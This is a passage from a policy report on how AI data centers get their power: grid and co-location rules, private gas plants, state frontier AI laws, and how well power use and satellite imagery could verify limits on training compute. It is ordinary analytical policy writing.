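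In a separate order in December 2025, FERC had already found PJM's treatment of co-located customers unfair and told it to offer new kinds of transmission service. FERC had earlier rejected the expansion of Amazon's direct supply from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, when PJM had no settled rules for such deals. Under the new services, a data center beside a power plant could reserve only as much grid power as it needed, or accept interruptions in exchange for a faster connection. This would make it easier to combine a private plant with a small grid connection, although the customer would still pay for its share of the grid.

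Congress may also change permitting rules. Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) used Project Jupiter to examine the proposed Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

The White House has pushed developers to supply or pay for their own power, mainly to keep household bills down. In January 2026, it and the governors of states in PJM's territory called for an auction that would give new power plants 15-year contracts paid for by technology companies. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the generation they need and to cover its full cost. The pledge is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces political embarrassment but no set penalty.

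### Do bring-your-own-power rules favor large firms?

The price of a plant alone would not shut out many frontier developers, but a mandatory version of the pledge could still favor large firms. Developers would have to commit to a plant before they could connect, and suppliers would want a tenant or guarantor first. The pledge's signatories are the five hyperscalers, OpenAI and xAI, all of which already have large power deals of their own or through a partner.

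Strict air rules have a similar effect. At Pandey and colleagues' prices, fuel cells cost $1,000 to $2,300 more per kilowatt than engines, which adds up to $2.5 billion to $5.6 billion for Project Jupiter and $330 million to $750 million for Nebius. Oracle can afford the extra cost more easily than a new company could. Yet Nebius, though far smaller than any hyperscaler, also switched to fuel cells. Its 10-year power agreement lets it pay over time, and its contract with Microsoft presumably reassured the supplier.

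Small sites also have an advantage in clean areas, because the thresholds apply to each plant. A 50 MW plant at the illustrative rate would emit about 48 tons of NOx and need only a minor-source permit, while a gigawatt plant would need the full review. This helps companies that run models for customers at small sites, but it does little for a new developer trying to train a frontier model, unless the developer can spread training across many sites.

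The effect of a bring-your-own-power rule would depend more on its details than on the principle. If a developer had to build a plant beside its campus, the rule would favor companies with capital, gas and a good site. If it could buy a share of a new plant anywhere in the region, smaller developers could buy jointly or through a supplier, and their costs would rise in proportion to their use. Letting developers qualify by cutting demand at peak hours would be cheaper still. The Texas co-location approvals already rely partly on such cuts.

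A rule that counted only a company's own contracts would be hardest on developers that rent, because a landlord could use its generation to qualify one tenant's campus before another's. A small lab's place in line could then depend on a competitor.

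## Oversight of AI developers when their power is private or foreign

Air agencies and utility commissions regulate how a campus gets its electricity, but they have no authority over the models trained there. In the United States, most regulation of those models comes from three states, whose AI safety laws do not mention electricity. A developer that moves from the grid to its own gas plant, or from Texas to Abu Dhabi, keeps the same duties if it still sells its models in the three states. Private or foreign power can still affect enforcement by changing what outsiders can see and who controls access to the site.

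### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. If a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws.

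New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests. In practice, the tests cover a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The New York column below comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column comes mostly from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

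| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Addresses a large developer must file | None | Main office and offices in New York | Main office and offices in Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

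None of the three measures requires developers to disclose where their data centers are. The Illinois audit comes closest to an inspection. Under the state senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but checks the developer's safety framework and reports rather than its computers. New York's law lets the office that runs it consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask developers for a list of training sites without a new statute.

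New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit may help New York defend against a claim that it is regulating commerce in other places. The limit makes little difference for commercial models, because nearly all of them have users in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard for the same reason. A model that a company trained in Texas and used only in its Texas offices would fall outside New York's law. California's law covers internal use, though the state would need some connection with the company to enforce it.

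The revenue test produces odd results when one developer rents from another. SpaceX's rental income counts toward xAI's revenue because the two are affiliates. Reflection AI, which leases chips from SpaceX, could spend $1.8 billion a year on compute and still have only the lighter duties if its own sales were below $500 million.

The New York and Illinois laws also leave a gap for governments. They define a "person" as a private party or nongovernmental organization, so they would not cover a model that a Gulf ministry trained itself. It is less clear whether they cover state-owned companies such as Humain, but none of these companies is known to have trained a frontier model.

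### What a private plant reveals

A campus with its own gas plant leaves more public evidence of its size than one that buys power from a utility. The air permit application lists the generators, and Epoch AI finds that these files often include blueprints, the address, the facility's owner and the number of buildings planned. Grid-powered campuses also file permits for their diesel backup generators. These permits used to be a good guide to a site's full power, but the largest AI campuses increasingly install much less backup than they need to run everything.

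Private plants are also easy to photograph. Gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks, while the plants that supply a grid-powered campus may be many miles away. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, with foundations for many more. After Cleanview published its first report on private plants, the US Senate asked for a briefing and then opened an investigation into many of the companies Cleanview had identified.

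Satellite images also help check companies' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public records with images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data center in Ajman, UAE. It found inconsistencies at both and concluded that nobody should rely on permits and company timelines alone. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one building on Google's Omaha campus, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

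A utility's meter shows when a site's computers start and how hard they run each hour, although these records are rarely public. At an off-grid site, the power plant's operator holds them. If the operator is a supplier such as VoltaGrid, a government could still demand the records from an outside company. xAI generates its own power, so it holds the records itself. But the pipeline company measures the gas, which is enough for a fair estimate of the plant's output.

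Hourly records could also give some idea of what the computers are doing. Training causes sharp swings in demand, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using power draw to help tell AI development from deployment. But the batteries that protect xAI's turbines from these swings would also hide most of the swings from anyone measuring gas use.

Neither kind of record shows whose models run on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the size of the Omaha campus but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

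### Using power to check limits on training

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI training and to verify them partly by tracking electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight detailed proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Six would use satellites, and five would monitor power consumption.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose one of the strictest forms of oversight. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They argue that transmission lines reveal large electrical loads, which could trigger an inspection, but an off-grid campus has no such lines.

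Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A building for that many chips covers only about 2,000 square meters, but it usually needs cooling towers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have them. The 10 MW figure rests on a single image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Epoch AI, which uses permits and news as well as images, estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It warns that it can easily miss sites below 100 MW.

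Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. The shortest time in which a site could reach a limit is:

Time = operations allowed ÷ (number of chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

The last figure is an H100's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so they might take two or three times as long as the table shows. The last column is for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

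| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁶ (state laws) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (proposed ban) | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760,000 | 1 GW | 18 hours | 11 minutes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 6 days | 1.4 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 58 days | 14 hours | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.6 years | 6 days | Unlikely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 16 years | 58 days | No |

A site that satellites would miss would need well over a year to reach the threshold in the state laws, so power use and satellite images are useful evidence. But a shipping container of chips could exceed the limit in the proposed ban in a few months. Scher and colleagues therefore rely mainly on counting chips, and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

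Power evidence will also get weaker as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per watt improves by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, chips five years newer than the H100 would do the work of 100,000 H100s on about 12 MW instead of 130 MW. At the 40 percent a year that EPRI's forecast used, they would need about 24 MW.

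These records show how much computing a site could do but not what it was used for. A gigawatt campus could pass 10²⁶ operations on a training run within a day, or it could spend the whole year answering customers' questions. This makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a developer meets a definition based on the size of a training run. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

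### Hiding a site that makes its own power

Off-grid generation makes it easier to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring electricity use requires utilities' cooperation, and that it fails when a site generates its own power off-grid. They add that policies telling data centers to supply their own power may make such sites seem normal. They could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

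*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, so a state might be able to covertly produce the power for a data center of that size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that building one on the seabed is technically feasible under demanding conditions. The ships and factories needed to build it would be the best clues to its existence. The paper also considers data centers in mines, with off-grid power and construction that looks like ordinary mining. These would be much easier to maintain than underwater ones and harder to spot during construction.

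Today's private gas plants are hard to hide because they need a pipeline and release heat and exhaust, and most of those in the United States file for permits. The more realistic concern is that a remote site with no power lines will no longer look suspicious once more than a hundred data centers have their own generators.

### Few large sites and many possible hosts

A gigawatt campus is about a hundred times the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, and it cannot move. Epoch AI expects sites to keep growing before training runs spread across multiple locations. If so, an inspector may have only a few dozen sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten also see an advantage in keeping chips together, because the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point.

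A private power plant gives the developer or its supplier control over whether a site has power. A government that wanted to stop a training run at a grid-connected site could go through the utility, although no AI law uses the emergency powers that grid operators such as ERCOT have over large customers. At an off-grid site, it would have to persuade the owner or stop the gas. If the site were abroad, it would also need the host government's help, but the US government can set conditions when it licenses the chips for export.

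Owners can also bargain over where they build. None of the five states with most of the planned private capacity has passed a law like SB 53. This matters little while such laws apply on the basis of training and sales, since a company can escape them only by giving up customers in California, New York and Illinois. It would matter much more if lawmakers required inspections or monitoring equipment at the data centers. A state that depended on a campus for jobs and tax revenue might then enforce the rules less strictly, and a developer could threaten to build its next campus elsewhere.

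That worry is plausible, but no study has measured whether developers with their own power, or with campuses abroad, get weaker oversight of their AI work. Such a study would be hard to do now because two of the three laws have not taken effect, and xAI is the only frontier developer that has generated its own power at scale for more than a year. Any difference between xAI and its rivals could have many causes besides its power supply.

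### What a landlord could report

The state laws put every duty on the company that trains the model. SpaceX has to report on xAI's models but not on what Anthropic does at Colossus, and a company that only rents out data centers has nothing to report. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require compute providers to check who their customers are, much as banks do.

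A company that rents out chips knows how many each customer rents and for how long. Regulators would find this information most useful for customers they are not already watching. If Reflection AI rents about 18,000 chips from SpaceX, as its payments suggest, it could pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month at peak H100 speed. SpaceX would know that Reflection had this capacity before Reflection published anything about a model. Regulators would learn little from the same information about Anthropic, whose first SpaceX lease covered enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in two days.

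Some landlords compete with their tenants. A duty to monitor customers' workloads would give SpaceX an official reason to study how Anthropic trains its models, and SpaceX can already end the leases at short notice. A narrower rule could require landlords to report only the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, in confidence, to a regulator. SpaceX already has this information in its contracts, so it would learn nothing new about Anthropic.

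Such a rule would also have to specify which owner reports. At OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, the building, the generators and the chips each have a different owner. Oracle, which owns the chips, is best placed to report because it knows how many there are and who uses them. If regulators asked the power supplier instead, they would learn how much electricity the site used but might never learn that OpenAI was the customer.
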